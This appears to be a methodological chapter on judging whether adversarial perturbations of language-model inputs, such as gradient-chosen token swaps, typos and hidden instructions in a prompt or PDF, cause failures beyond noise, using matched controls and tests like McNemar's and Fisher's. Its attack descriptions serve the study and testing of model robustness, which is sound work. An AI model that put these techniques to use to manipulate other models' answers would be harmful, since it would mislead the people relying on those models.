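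These results cover only the items on which the search succeeded. To measure the method's effect on all 83 items, the tester should also run fresh pairs for the rest, choosing each item's perturbation by a rule set in advance, such as using the last edit tried.

Testers who already have several answers to both versions can hold some out instead of collecting new ones. Zhang and Long held out one run with skills and one without from each combination of agent and task, and averaged over 2,000 random splits. They tested a rule that uses skills only where the success rate without them is below 80%. On the same runs that guided its decisions, the rule seemed to beat always using skills by 2.9 points. When they shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills", which removes any real effect, it still seemed to gain 4.5 points. On the held-out runs, the gain was 0.1 points.

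Real effects can still appear in held-out runs. Zhang and Long also selected the combinations in which skills appeared to do harm. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 on the held-out runs, but the 95% interval (2.7 to 16.8) excluded zero. They warn against reading the ratio of the two losses as the share of harm that is real, because the selected combinations differ from each other and a problem affecting several runs at once could also have contributed.

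Fresh runs are much less informative at temperature zero. If the setup is perfectly repeatable, the model will answer the original item correctly and the chosen perturbed version incorrectly every time, even if the correct answer and a wrong one were nearly tied. Repeating both versions with newly drawn solved examples can reveal some of these near-ties, because the model will then sometimes get the original wrong too. But to learn whether the attack does more than arbitrary editing, the tester has to compare it with a random search that gets the same number of attempts.

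## Choosing a control for the perturbation

A control is a second test on the same items, using an input that shares one feature with the attack but has no hostile purpose. If the model fails as often on the control as on the attack, the shared feature may explain all the failures. A random search shares the number of attempts. Other controls share the number of words changed, their positions, or the length of the added text:

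| Control | Example for the spoon item | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The original question again | The model's answers vary anyway |
| Paraphrase of equal size | "A metal spoon seems cooler than a wooden spoon in the same room. What is the reason?" | Any rewording this large changes answers |
| Random edit at the same positions | Random words wherever the attacker replaced one | Editing damages the text, whichever words go in |
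| Irrelevant added text | A passage about train timetables, as long as the text the attacker added | A longer prompt changes answers |
| Random search | As many arbitrary rewordings as the attacker tried | With enough tries, some edit will work |

An attack may flip far more answers than rerunning the original input but no more than paraphrasing it, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which of these controls the attack exceeded.

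### Swapping a patient's gender

Researchers often look for bias by changing one detail in a question and counting how many answers change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark. They left out questions where gender matters medically, so the right answers should have stayed the same. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions.

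As a control, the researchers had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap had. The tested model changed its answer on 14.1% of the paraphrased questions. The difference between this and the gender swap is about 7 questions out of 919, which could easily be chance, so the gender-swap result is not good evidence that the model treats men and women differently.

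The result for a model with 70 billion parameters was different, though it isn't in the paper's abstract. The model changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a statistically significant difference. Gender itself does seem to affect the larger model's answers, but the effect is closer to 1.4 percentage points than to 7.4.

The paraphrase is useful because an edit always changes more than one thing. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens the model processes, and some answers may change for that reason alone. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. A paraphrase changes the tokens but not the gender, so it shows roughly how much new tokens contribute. Yang and colleagues don't report how often answers change when the same MedQA questions are rerun, so part of both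 percentages may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Fourteen effects against reruns, two against paraphrases

Yang and colleagues then returned to an earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). It had asked four language models and 36 medical students three yes-or-no questions about patients: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, and needed resources such as a lab test. A language model had edited the case descriptions by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by adding hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of" or colourful expressions such as "wow" and "really". The models' decisions changed more than the students' did. Gourabathina and colleagues suggested that models may rely on gender and style cues, but they did not compare the changes in the models' decisions with those caused by a harmless paraphrase.

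Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 100 case descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models, and added paraphrases. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, the edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only five. All five involved the colourful edit on the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases on any question. For the question about managing at home, the colourful edit changed the answer in 17 more cases out of 100 than the paraphrase did.

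They also used reruns as a control, collecting ten answers to every version at temperature 0.7. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling could explain, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with the paraphrases. A tester who had used only the reruns would have reported 14 effects, including one for hedging in every combination of question and model.

The edits behind those 12 effects did change the answers more than a rerun would, but not detectably more than a harmless rewording would. The paraphrase test is also harder to pass because it checks whether the edit changes the answers more than a paraphrase does, while the rerun test checks for any difference between the edited and original versions. The two tests also use different measurements. The rerun test uses the ten sampled answers, while two of the five measures in the paraphrase test use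 the model's probabilities and the other three use a majority vote over three sampled answers. Some of the 12 effects may have failed the paraphrase test because of these differences, but Yang and colleagues don't try to work out how many.

The new analysis collected no new answers from people, so language models may still vary more than medical students when someone edits a case description, as originally claimed. But the idea that gender in particular causes the variation has lost support.

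### Matching the size of the edit

Paraphrases that change more words can flip more answers. Yang and colleagues made paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens and gave them to the smaller Llama model. As the share of changed tokens grew, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on the question about managing at home and from 5% to 13% on the question about a visit. It stayed flat on the question about resources, where the model answered yes on 99 of the 100 unedited cases and so had little room to change.

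Suppose an attack changes 40% of the tokens and the paraphrase changes 5%. The attack will look powerful partly because it is a bigger edit. If the attack changes 3% and the paraphrase 20%, the attack will look weaker than it is. Yang and colleagues therefore matched every paraphrase to the edit it was compared with, using

edit size = (tokens inserted + deleted + replaced) / tokens in the original

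where the numerator is the smallest number of such steps that turns one text into the other. GPT-5.2 wrote a paraphrase, a program measured its size, and GPT-5.2 tried again, up to 50 times, until the size was within half a percentage point of the target. In a post about arms that hurt after sneezing, for example, swapping the gender changed one of 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly". Fifty tries may sound like an attack, but the choice depended only on the size of the edit and never on how the Llama model answered.

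This worked well for small edits and badly for large ones. The paraphrases came within half a point of the target for 153 of the 157 edits that changed up to 5% of the tokens, for all 47 that changed between 5% and 20%, and for only 43 of the 196 larger edits. For example, the colourful version of the sneezing post made 222 changes to a 58-token text, and the closest paraphrase made 142.

All the poorly matched paraphrases were too small. A smaller paraphrase should change fewer answers, which makes the edit easier to tell apart from it. The hedging edits failed even against this easier control, so the mismatch doesn't weaken that result. The mismatch may have helped the colourful edit, although half of the colourful edits had a paraphrase that reached at least 97% of the target size.

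Yang and colleagues also tried a much smaller control, a single sentence at the start of each case: "A family member came with me to the appointment." Measured against this sentence instead of the paraphrases, the colourful edit's excess flips on managing at home rose from 17 to 26 points for the smaller model and from 2 to 10 for the larger one. The colourful edit was the same in both comparisons, while the added sentence is far shorter than the typical colourful rewrite.

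Two edits can change the same number of tokens and still not be comparable. Changing "somewhat" to "fairly" and changing "metal" to "plastic" are both one-word edits, but the second ruins the spoon question. A tester should also match the paraphrase to the attack in the kind of edit and its location. If the attack rewords only the answer options, the paraphrase should too.

### Checking that the comparison works

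If an attack flips no more answers than its control, the test may be unable to detect any effect. A positive check can reveal this by using an edit that should obviously have an effect, while a negative check uses an edit that should have none.

For the positive check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. For the negative check, they asked the same question but made the patient one year older instead. They tested five measures on each model, and only one of the ten results was significant at the 5% level. That result, on the smaller model, was barely significant (p = 0.046), and one like it is unsurprising in ten tests.

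The positive check is very easy to pass, because a test that detects a difference of 84 points could still miss one of 5. A harder check used short biographies of professors and nurses. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B for each person's profession, then changed the person's gender. Changing it to female lowered the odds of "professor" by almost 40%. The model usually gave its original answer such a high probability that the shift in odds rarely changed it, and gender swaps flipped the answer only 0.7 points more often than paraphrases did. The comparison still detected the effect, but it used 4,472 biographies. The medical comparison had only 100 cases and could have missed a similar effect.

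A tester can build both the positive and negative checks from the test items. The question about a spoon just taken out of the freezer makes a good positive check because a competent model should change its answer from B to A, the correct answer. If the answer doesn't change, the tester should suspect the parser or the prompts. Changing the number printed next to the question makes a simple negative check.

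### Which way the answers move

A flip rate ignores the direction of a change, but direction matters in two other bias tests that Yang and colleagues repeated. In one of them, Q-Pain, which concerns treatment for pain, they found significant differences between demographic groups in 5 of 28 comparisons for GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. In 4 of those 5, a paraphrase also had a significant effect. This overlap is weak evidence against racial bias, because two significant effects can still differ in size or direction.

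The other test, DiscrimEval, has scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. When the person was Black instead of white, the larger Llama model's log-odds of a yes rose by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. The significance tests compared only the size of the changes in the answers, not their direction. If paraphrases raised the log-odds in half of the scenarios and lowered them in the other half, and a change of race raised them by the same amount in nearly all scenarios, these tests would find no difference between the two, even though only the change of race would favour one group.

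An attacker also wants answers to change in one direction, from right to wrong. Suppose an attack and a control paraphrase each flip 60 of 400 answers between right and wrong, a rate of 15%. The attack causes 50 harmful flips and 10 repairing ones, which lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. The paraphrase causes 32 harmful flips and 28 repairing ones, which lowers accuracy by 1 point. The tester should therefore report harmful and repairing flips separately for both the attack and the control.

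### Random words in the same places

Some attacks leave the text visibly damaged, with misspelled words or words that don't fit. A fluent paraphrase would be too weak a control for these attacks, because damage alone can lower a model's score. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put random typing errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in benchmark questions and tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, accuracy fell as errors increased, by up to 10.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. If a spelling attack lowered this model's accuracy by 12%, random typing errors could account for most of the drop.

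The size of the drop depends on the model and the questions. On MuSR, the set of reasoning problems, Phi-4 lost up to 9.79% while some smaller models improved slightly. Two small Gemma models did better on MMLU-Pro with typing errors than without. No standard allowance exists for a tester to subtract, so the tester has to test the random errors on the same items and model as the attack.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched an attack with its control token by token. The attack, based on a method called HotFlip, picks random positions in a text. At each position, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which 50 replacement tokens would most increase the model's error. It then tries all 50 and keeps the one that increases the error most, if any does. The control puts a random token in each position where the attack replaced one, so the two differ only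 in the tokens chosen.

The test used passages from WikiText-2, a collection of ordinary prose, and not multiple-choice questions. The error is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of the text, so higher numbers mean worse predictions. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the results were:

| Share of tokens selected for editing | Unchanged text | Random tokens | Attack |
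|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.92 | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| 30% | 3.92 | 8.52 | 11.03 |

The attack did more harm than random tokens in all six models that Chan and colleagues tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen models). But random tokens alone produced 61% of the increase in the upper row and 65% in the lower row. Without the control, a reader would credit the whole increase to the attack's choice of tokens.

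The comparison still favours the attack, because it had up to 50 tries at each position and the control had one. When Chan and colleagues let the attack try only one candidate per position, its error at the 30% level was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates it was 11.65. Much of the attack's advantage may therefore come from trying many tokens and keeping the most harmful one, rather than from the gradients. This is only a rough inference, because an attack with one candidate probably rejects more edits and changes fewer tokens. A control that tried 50 random tokens per position and kept the most harmful one would settle the question, but Chan and colleagues didn't run one.

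Random tokens can also turn a multiple-choice question into nonsense or change its right answer. If the attacker may use only synonyms, the control should use random choices from the same synonyms, and someone should check that the answer key still applies.

### Added text with no meaning

Other attacks leave the question unchanged and add text to the prompt, such as a hidden instruction. The extra length might change answers regardless of the text's content. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this by placing about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made of random letters, before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without added text and twice after each of ten different texts. Most of the models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

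Accuracy usually changed very little. The scores on individual questions changed more, some for the better and some for the worse. These are the results for four of the eight models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Average change per question, in either direction | Average loss on the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
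| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's overall accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy on 50 of the 500 questions fell by an average of 15.9 points. A tester who used only questions the model had just answered correctly would miss the gains on other questions.

The last two columns already exclude an estimate of the sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues made this estimate by drawing answers from the runs without added text and treating some of them as if they came from runs with it. GPT-5.4 seemed to lose 36.8 points on its worst tenth of questions, but this simulation showed a loss of 10.6 points with no added text, because of regression to the mean. The table gives the difference, 26.2 points. The researchers also chose the worst tenth from half of the runs and measured the loss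 on the other half. The loss was still 29.0 points, so the effect is real for these questions.

The filler used as a control should be as long as the attacker's text. Ten tokens changed some results, but mostly on different questions than 10,000 tokens did. For GPT-5.4, the changes at the two lengths were almost uncorrelated (0.08). The content of the filler matters too. Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, web pages and a history of unrelated questions and answers, and the changes from different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. A tester should therefore use several pieces of filler.

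Results from one model can't serve as a control for another. On MMLU-Pro, the changes were fairly repeatable within each model, but their average correlation between models was 0.00. This also limits what selective attacks can show. Dubrovsky and colleagues, for example, looked for edits that harm one model but not others. If gibberish can harm one model on questions where others do fine, selective harm doesn't show that the attacker found a weakness specific to the target. The harm could come from ordinary fragility that affects different questions in different models.

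Both arms also have to use the same reasoning instructions. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the average change per question on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

In a test of hidden instructions, the filler should have the same position and format as the instruction, for example white text in the same PDF. If the instruction tells the model to choose D, the tester should also count how often the model chooses D with the filler, since some models will choose D without being told to.

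### The same number of tries

All the controls so far can be unfair if the attacker tries many edits per item and the control tries only one. A random search removes this advantage by making as many requests to the model as the attack does, including any the attack uses to decide which word to replace. It draws edits at random from those the attacker may use, with the same limit on their size and the same check that the meaning hasn't changed. If the attack stops at the first edit that makes the model fail, the random search does too.

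An invented test shows how much depends on this. The model has answered 300 items correctly, and the attacker may try up to ten rewordings of each:

| Input | Tries per item | Items with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1 | 9 (3%) |
| Original question | 10 | 24 (8%) |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1 | 21 (7%) |
| Random search among harmless paraphrases | up to 10 | 66 (22%) |
| Attack | up to 10 | 75 (25%) |

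The attack beats a single rerun by 22 points, a single paraphrase by 18 points and the random search by 3 points. It clearly finds failures that rerunning the original question doesn't. But if the attacker claims to have a clever way of choosing words, the relevant comparison is with the random search, and the tester would have to check that the 3-point gap isn't due to chance. The tester can then rerun the chosen edits from both searches, along with the original questions, to see how many of the failures repeat.

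### Is a paraphrase too strict?

A paraphrase control can set the baseline too high, because some paraphrases change what the question means. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a medical case can shift the emphasis, or make the patient sound less reliable, so that a different answer becomes reasonable. Suppose an attack flips 12 answers out of 100 and paraphrases flip 10, but 4 of those 10 paraphrases changed the question's meaning. Ordinary sensitivity to wording then accounts for only 6 flips, so the attack's lead is 6 points instead of 2.

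The remedy is to check the answer key the same way for the paraphrases and the attack's edits. If the tester removes paraphrases that make the key wrong but keeps attacks that do so, the bias reverses.

Another objection is that general fragility is harmful too. If an attacker pushes a competitor's model down a leaderboard by swapping synonyms, the competitor loses its place even if random synonyms would have worked just as well. Likewise, a model that changes 14% of its diagnoses when someone rewords a sentence is worrying, whether or not it has a gender bias. The paraphrase result still points to a problem, but one that a remedy aimed only at gender bias probably wouldn't fix.

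Both objections seem right. They limit what we can conclude when an edit fails to beat the control, but neither is a reason to drop it. Yang and colleagues read such a result as "indistinguishable from the control", not as proof that the edit has no effect. They also present the paraphrase as one reasonable control among several, and argue mainly that researchers should compare their edits with some control.

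### Two claims and the controls they need

The claim that the input change causes failures needs a rerun control. The tester either runs the unchanged item under the same settings and with the same number of tries, or selects the edits first and then makes fresh runs of both versions. At temperature zero, reruns may not vary, in which case any flip counts as an effect of the change. The claim is true even if a misplaced comma would also have flipped the answer.

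To show that an attack does more than an ordinary edit, the tester needs a matched control, which is a harmless edit of the same size and kind, found with the same number of attempts. If the attack rewords questions, the control is a random search among paraphrases of equal size. If it damages words, the control is random damage at the same positions, with as many candidates as the attacker tried. If it adds an instruction, the control is filler of the same length, and if the attacker tried 20 instructions, the tester should try 20 pieces of filler.

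A teacher protecting an exam mainly needs the rerun control, because the aim is for chatbots to fail for any reason. A matched control could still save the teacher some work if it shows that random invisible characters work as well as carefully chosen ones. Researchers who propose a new attack need the matched control, because without it they may have only rediscovered that models are sensitive to wording. A company deciding how to defend its model also needs it. If random edits cause failures on 22% of items and the attack causes failures on 25%, a filter that detects only this attack will leave most of the problem in place.

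## Testing whether the effect exceeds noise

In the invented comparison of an attack with a random search, the attack made the model fail on 75 of 300 items and the random search on 66. To check whether luck could explain the gap, a tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so a perturbation that does nothing will look significant up to one time in twenty.

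The right test depends on the claim and on which answers the tester has collected:

| Claim | Answers needed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The method lowers accuracy on a benchmark | One per item and version | McNemar's test |
| This edit lowers accuracy on this item | Many to both versions of the item | Fisher's exact test |
| The method changes more answers than a control does | One each to the original, the attack and the control | Resampling of items |

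### Harmful flips against repairing flips

Suppose a tester asks every item on a benchmark once in its original form and once perturbed, and finds 30 harmful flips and 14 repairing ones. If the perturbation has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test gives the probability that 44 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14. For b harmful and c repairing flips, the usual approximation is

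statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where subtracting 1 corrects for the fact that flips come in whole numbers. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Here the statistic is 15² / 44 = 5.11, and the p-value is about 0.02.

Items that stay correct or stay wrong don't enter the formula. A larger net loss can be weaker evidence. The earlier invented test, with 60 harmful and 40 repairing flips, had a net loss of 20 correct answers, compared with 16 here. But its statistic is only 3.61, and its p-value is 0.06.

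With few flips, the tester should use the exact version of the test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. Five flips in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so a test with fewer than six flips can never be significant at the 0.05 threshold. The exact and approximate versions can also fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions and got a p-value of 0.049 with the approximation and 0.054 with the exact test. These values are too close to justify treating the two results differently.

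McNemar's test takes into account that both answers belong to the same item, and ignoring this can change the result. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) damaged recordings of customer-service calls in six ways and checked whether an audio model and a group of people lowered their ratings on eight quality scales. Each of the 48 comparisons used at most eight clips. Seven were significant when the two sets of ratings were treated as independent, but only two were significant with McNemar's test. For one kind of damage, the model lowered its rating for natural-sounding speech on four of eight clips and the people on none. Four such disagreements would all go the same way 12.5% of the time by chance, so this difference isn't significant.

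Pairing usually makes a test more sensitive. Kotawala found that, across 40 pairs of models, a paired test typically needed less than half the number of items given by the standard formula for independent samples.

McNemar's test also ignores changes from one wrong option to another. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four models multiple-choice questions about breast X-rays, then shuffled the options and added fillers such as "Not Assessable". On one task, Qwen2-VL-7B changed its answer on 99% of the questions. It had been right on only 2.9% of them, so hardly any of these changes could be from right to wrong. The researchers separately report the changes that helped accuracy, hurt it and made no difference to it, and use McNemar's test only for the imbalance between the first two.

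That task had 5,106 questions, so even a small net change can be statistically significant. If 10% of the answers switched between correct and wrong, a net change of 0.9 percentage points would be enough. A tester should therefore always report the size of the change along with the p-value.

### Eight flips against none

McNemar's test fails badly if the tester has discarded the items that the model got wrong at baseline. In the earlier invented test of 100 items, the perturbation has no effect and the model answers 83 items correctly at baseline. On average, about 8 correct answers become wrong and about 8 wrong answers become correct. With all 100 items included, McNemar's test compares 8 flips with 8 and correctly shows no sign of an effect.

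Now suppose the tester perturbs only the 83 items that the model got right. The 8 harmful flips still occur, but repairing flips cannot, because every answer started out correct. The exact test compares 8 flips with 0 and gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008. The result looks highly significant even though the perturbation had no effect. More data makes this worse, since 1,000 items would give about 79 flips against 0.

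The false-success rate from the earlier section shows how many such flips to expect, but it doesn't make the test valid. For a valid test, the tester can either use all the items or rerun both versions of the selected ones. The model can then get either version wrong in the rerun, so flips can go both ways again.

The tester can also compare the attack with a control on the selected items, because the model can fail under either. Suppose that in the comparison at the start of this section, the model failed on 45 items under both the attack and the random search, 30 only under the attack, and 21 only under the random search. McNemar's statistic for 30 against 21 is 1.25 and the p-value is 0.26, so chance could easily explain the attack's nine additional failures.

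### One item, many answers

Suppose the model answers the original spoon question correctly in 10 of 10 runs and the reworded one in 5 of 10. Fisher's exact test holds the total of 5 wrong answers fixed and calculates the probability that they would all occur in the reworded runs by chance. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 of the 20 runs, and 252 of them include only reworded runs, so the probability is 1.6%. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.03.

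| Correct answers to the reworded item, when the original gets 10 of 10 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.01 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.003 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.0007 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.0001 |

With ten runs per version, a test can detect only very large effects. A fall from 10 out of 10 to 6 out of 10 isn't significant, even though a real drop of 40 percentage points on an item would matter a great deal.

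The test assumes the runs are independent draws. If the setup is fully repeatable at temperature zero, ten runs of each version produce ten copies of the same answer. Entering them as 10 of 10 against 0 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.00001, but the tester has in effect seen only one answer to each version.

The test also assumes that the tester didn't choose the item because of the runs being tested. A model with a 74% chance of answering an item correctly will sometimes get 10 of 10 by luck. If the tester picks the item because of that score and the rewording has no effect, the model will still get 5 or fewer of the next 10 right about 9% of the time, roughly three times the p-value. Fresh runs of the original wording solve this problem too.

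### Two hundred items at once

A tester who applies Fisher's test to 200 items could get up to ten significant results, on average, from perturbations that do nothing. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 200 items, the threshold is 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, so a model that scores 10 of 10 on the original item has to score 1 of 10 or lower on the reworded one for the drop to be significant.

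With more runs, the test can detect smaller drops in accuracy. With 30 runs per version, a fall from 30 to 18 correct answers passes the same threshold. The tester could therefore screen all 200 items with ten runs each, then collect 30 fresh runs for the most promising ones.

With very little data, no result can pass the significance threshold. In the audio study by Sayyad and colleagues, the most extreme result possible, with all eight clips differing in the same direction, has a p-value of 0.008, but the Bonferroni threshold for 48 comparisons is about 0.001.

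Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) combines it with exact McNemar tests to compare ways to fix the formal problem descriptions that language models write for solver programs.

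Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. False-discovery control has a looser aim, which is that on average no more than 5% of the items on the final list are false alarms. In its usual form, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / number of tests

and then counts that item and all those before it as discoveries. Suppose that, among 200 items, 2 fall from 10 correct answers to 1, 4 fall to 2, 8 fall to 3, and all the rest have p-values above 0.1. Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first 2 items. False-discovery control accepts all 14, because the 14th p-value is 0.0031 and its threshold is 0.05 × 14 / 200 = 0.0035.

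A tester who wants to publish one item as proof of a weakness should use the Bonferroni or Holm correction. A tester who wants a list of fragile items for further study can tolerate a few false entries, and will find many more real ones by controlling the false discovery rate. The number of tests has to include everything the tester tried, so five attack methods on four models count as 20 tests even if only one result appears in the report.

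### When answers move in both directions

Some perturbations change many of a model's answers without making it less accurate. If a rewording changes 60 answers from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, McNemar's test shows no effect because the changes cancel out. The tester can instead compare how many answers change under the perturbation with how many change under a harmless control.

Suppose an attack changes 72 of 400 answers and a matched paraphrase changes 48, a difference of 6 percentage points. A method called the bootstrap shows how much this difference might vary with other items:

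1. Draw 400 items at random from the 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, take its answers to the original, the attack and the paraphrase together.
3. Calculate the difference between the two flip rates.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the difference is zero or less.

The share in the last step is the p-value for the claim that the attack changes more answers than the paraphrase. If 20 items changed under both the attack and the paraphrase, the differences have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and about 3 in 1,000 are zero or less. Drawing the items separately for each would raise the standard deviation to 2.5 points, because it discards the pairing.

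Yang and colleagues used this method for their gender swaps. With 10,000 draws, the p-value for the difference between gender swaps and paraphrases was 0.27 for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger one.

### Shifts that don't change the answer

A flip rate misses any change that leaves the top answer in place. If the probability of the right option falls from 95% to 85%, the model has become three times as likely to answer wrongly, but its greedy answer is the same. A tester who can read the probabilities can measure such shifts with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. If P and Q are the original and changed distributions and M is their average, then

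JSD = ½ × sum of P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)] + ½ × sum of Q(k) log₂[Q(k) / M(k)]

where each sum runs over the options k. Either sum on its own is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Take a question with two options. P is 95% and 5%, Q is 85% and 15%, so M is 90% and 10%. The two sums are 0.024 and 0.018, and the JSD is half their total, or 0.021. Compare this with two other shifts:

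| Probability of the first option | Does the top answer change? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | no | 0.021 |
| 52% to 48% | yes | 0.001 |
| 95% to 5% | yes | 0.714 |

The second and third shifts count equally toward the flip rate and the first does not count, although the first is about 18 times as large as the second by JSD.

To test an attack against a control, the tester calculates two divergences per item, one between the original and the attack and one between the original and the control. The tester then uses a paired t-test to check whether the attack divergence is larger on average.

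Yang and colleagues used simulations to see how often each measure would detect a real effect. They started from the Llama models' actual log-odds of a yes on the medical questions and added random noise to imitate a paraphrase. To imitate a targeted edit, they added the same amount of noise plus an extra random shift. They varied the size of the extra shift and ran 1,000 simulations per setting. For the smaller model's answers about whether a patient needs a visit, JSD detected moderate shifts almost every time, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than the 5% expected from chance. With no extra shift, the tests gave false alarms 4.3% of the time on average, so JSD's advantage didn't come from a looser standard.

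The comparison somewhat disadvantages the flip rate because JSD was computed from the exact probabilities, while the flip rate used a single randomly drawn answer per prompt, which added sampling noise. Using greedy answers or averaging over many runs would probably have narrowed the gap. The extra shift was also equally likely to go up or down, unlike the shift from a successful attack.

JSD's advantage over the flip rate is smaller on real data but still useful. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 1,724 biographies, the p-value for the smaller Qwen model was 0.09 with the flip rate and 0.00002 with JSD. On the MedQA diagnosis questions, the larger model's p-values were much closer, at 0.04 with the flip rate and 0.02 with JSD.

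JSD is the same whether the probability of the correct option rises from 85% to 95% or falls from 95% to 85%. For a hostile change, the tester should therefore also test the average change in that probability. Neither measure is available when a service hides the probabilities. For models that reason before answering, the probabilities of the final letter capture only part of the uncertainty.

### Comparing samples of answers

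A divergence estimated from sampled answers is biased upwards. Suppose the true chance of a correct answer is 70% for both versions, and ten runs of each happen to give 8 and 6 correct answers. The JSD between the two samples is 0.035, larger than for the real shift from 95% to 85%.

A permutation test can check whether the effect exceeds noise. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to the original and ten to the edited version of each case, then calculated the average JSD over 100 cases. Next, they mixed the 20 answers for each case, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculated the average again. They repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these random averages that are at least as large as the real one. Cases with 20 identical answers don't affect the p-value, because their JSD is zero however the answers are split. In some of the comparisons,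 only 7 of the 100 cases had answers that varied.

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) introduces a similar test for open-ended replies. The test samples many replies to the original and the changed prompt and turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar the original replies are to each other and to the replies to the changed prompt. If the change has no effect, these two sets of similarities should look alike. The JSD between them measures the size of the effect, and a permutation test gives the p-value. The permutation test has to shuffle whole replies rather than individual similarities, because each reply is used to compute many similarities.

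Rauba and colleagues applied this to harmless paraphrases, using a significance threshold of 0.05. The share of paraphrases with a significant effect was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 33% for Gemma 2 9B. The test would produce GPT-3.5's 5% even if paraphrasing had no effect. The results only weakly support the clear trend they see towards greater robustness in more advanced models. GPT-2, by far the oldest of the nine models, had 18%, and GPT-4's figure had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across five repetitions.

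The tester can compare multiple-choice answers by option, without measuring their meaning, and so can apply the permutation test directly to the counts of A, B, C, D and garbled output. Unlike a test that only compares right and wrong answers, this also detects a shift from one wrong option to another, which matters to an attacker who wants a specific option.

### More answers or more items

The split that Wang makes between prediction noise (varying answers) and data noise (the choice of questions) also applies to a change in accuracy. For two versions of n items, with k answers to each version, it is

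variance of the measured change = [variance of (q − p) across items + average of (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / k] / n

The first term is data noise, which arises here because a perturbation may do great harm to some items and none to others. The second is prediction noise, the only part that more answers per item can reduce. An invented example, with 0.04 for the first term and 0.16 for the average in the second, shows the consequences:

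| Items | Answers per version | Requests | Standard error of the change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 20 | 8,000 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.4 points |

Asking 1,000 items once each is better than asking 200 items 20 times each, and takes a quarter of the requests. Repeating items makes sense when the tester has run out of suitable new ones.

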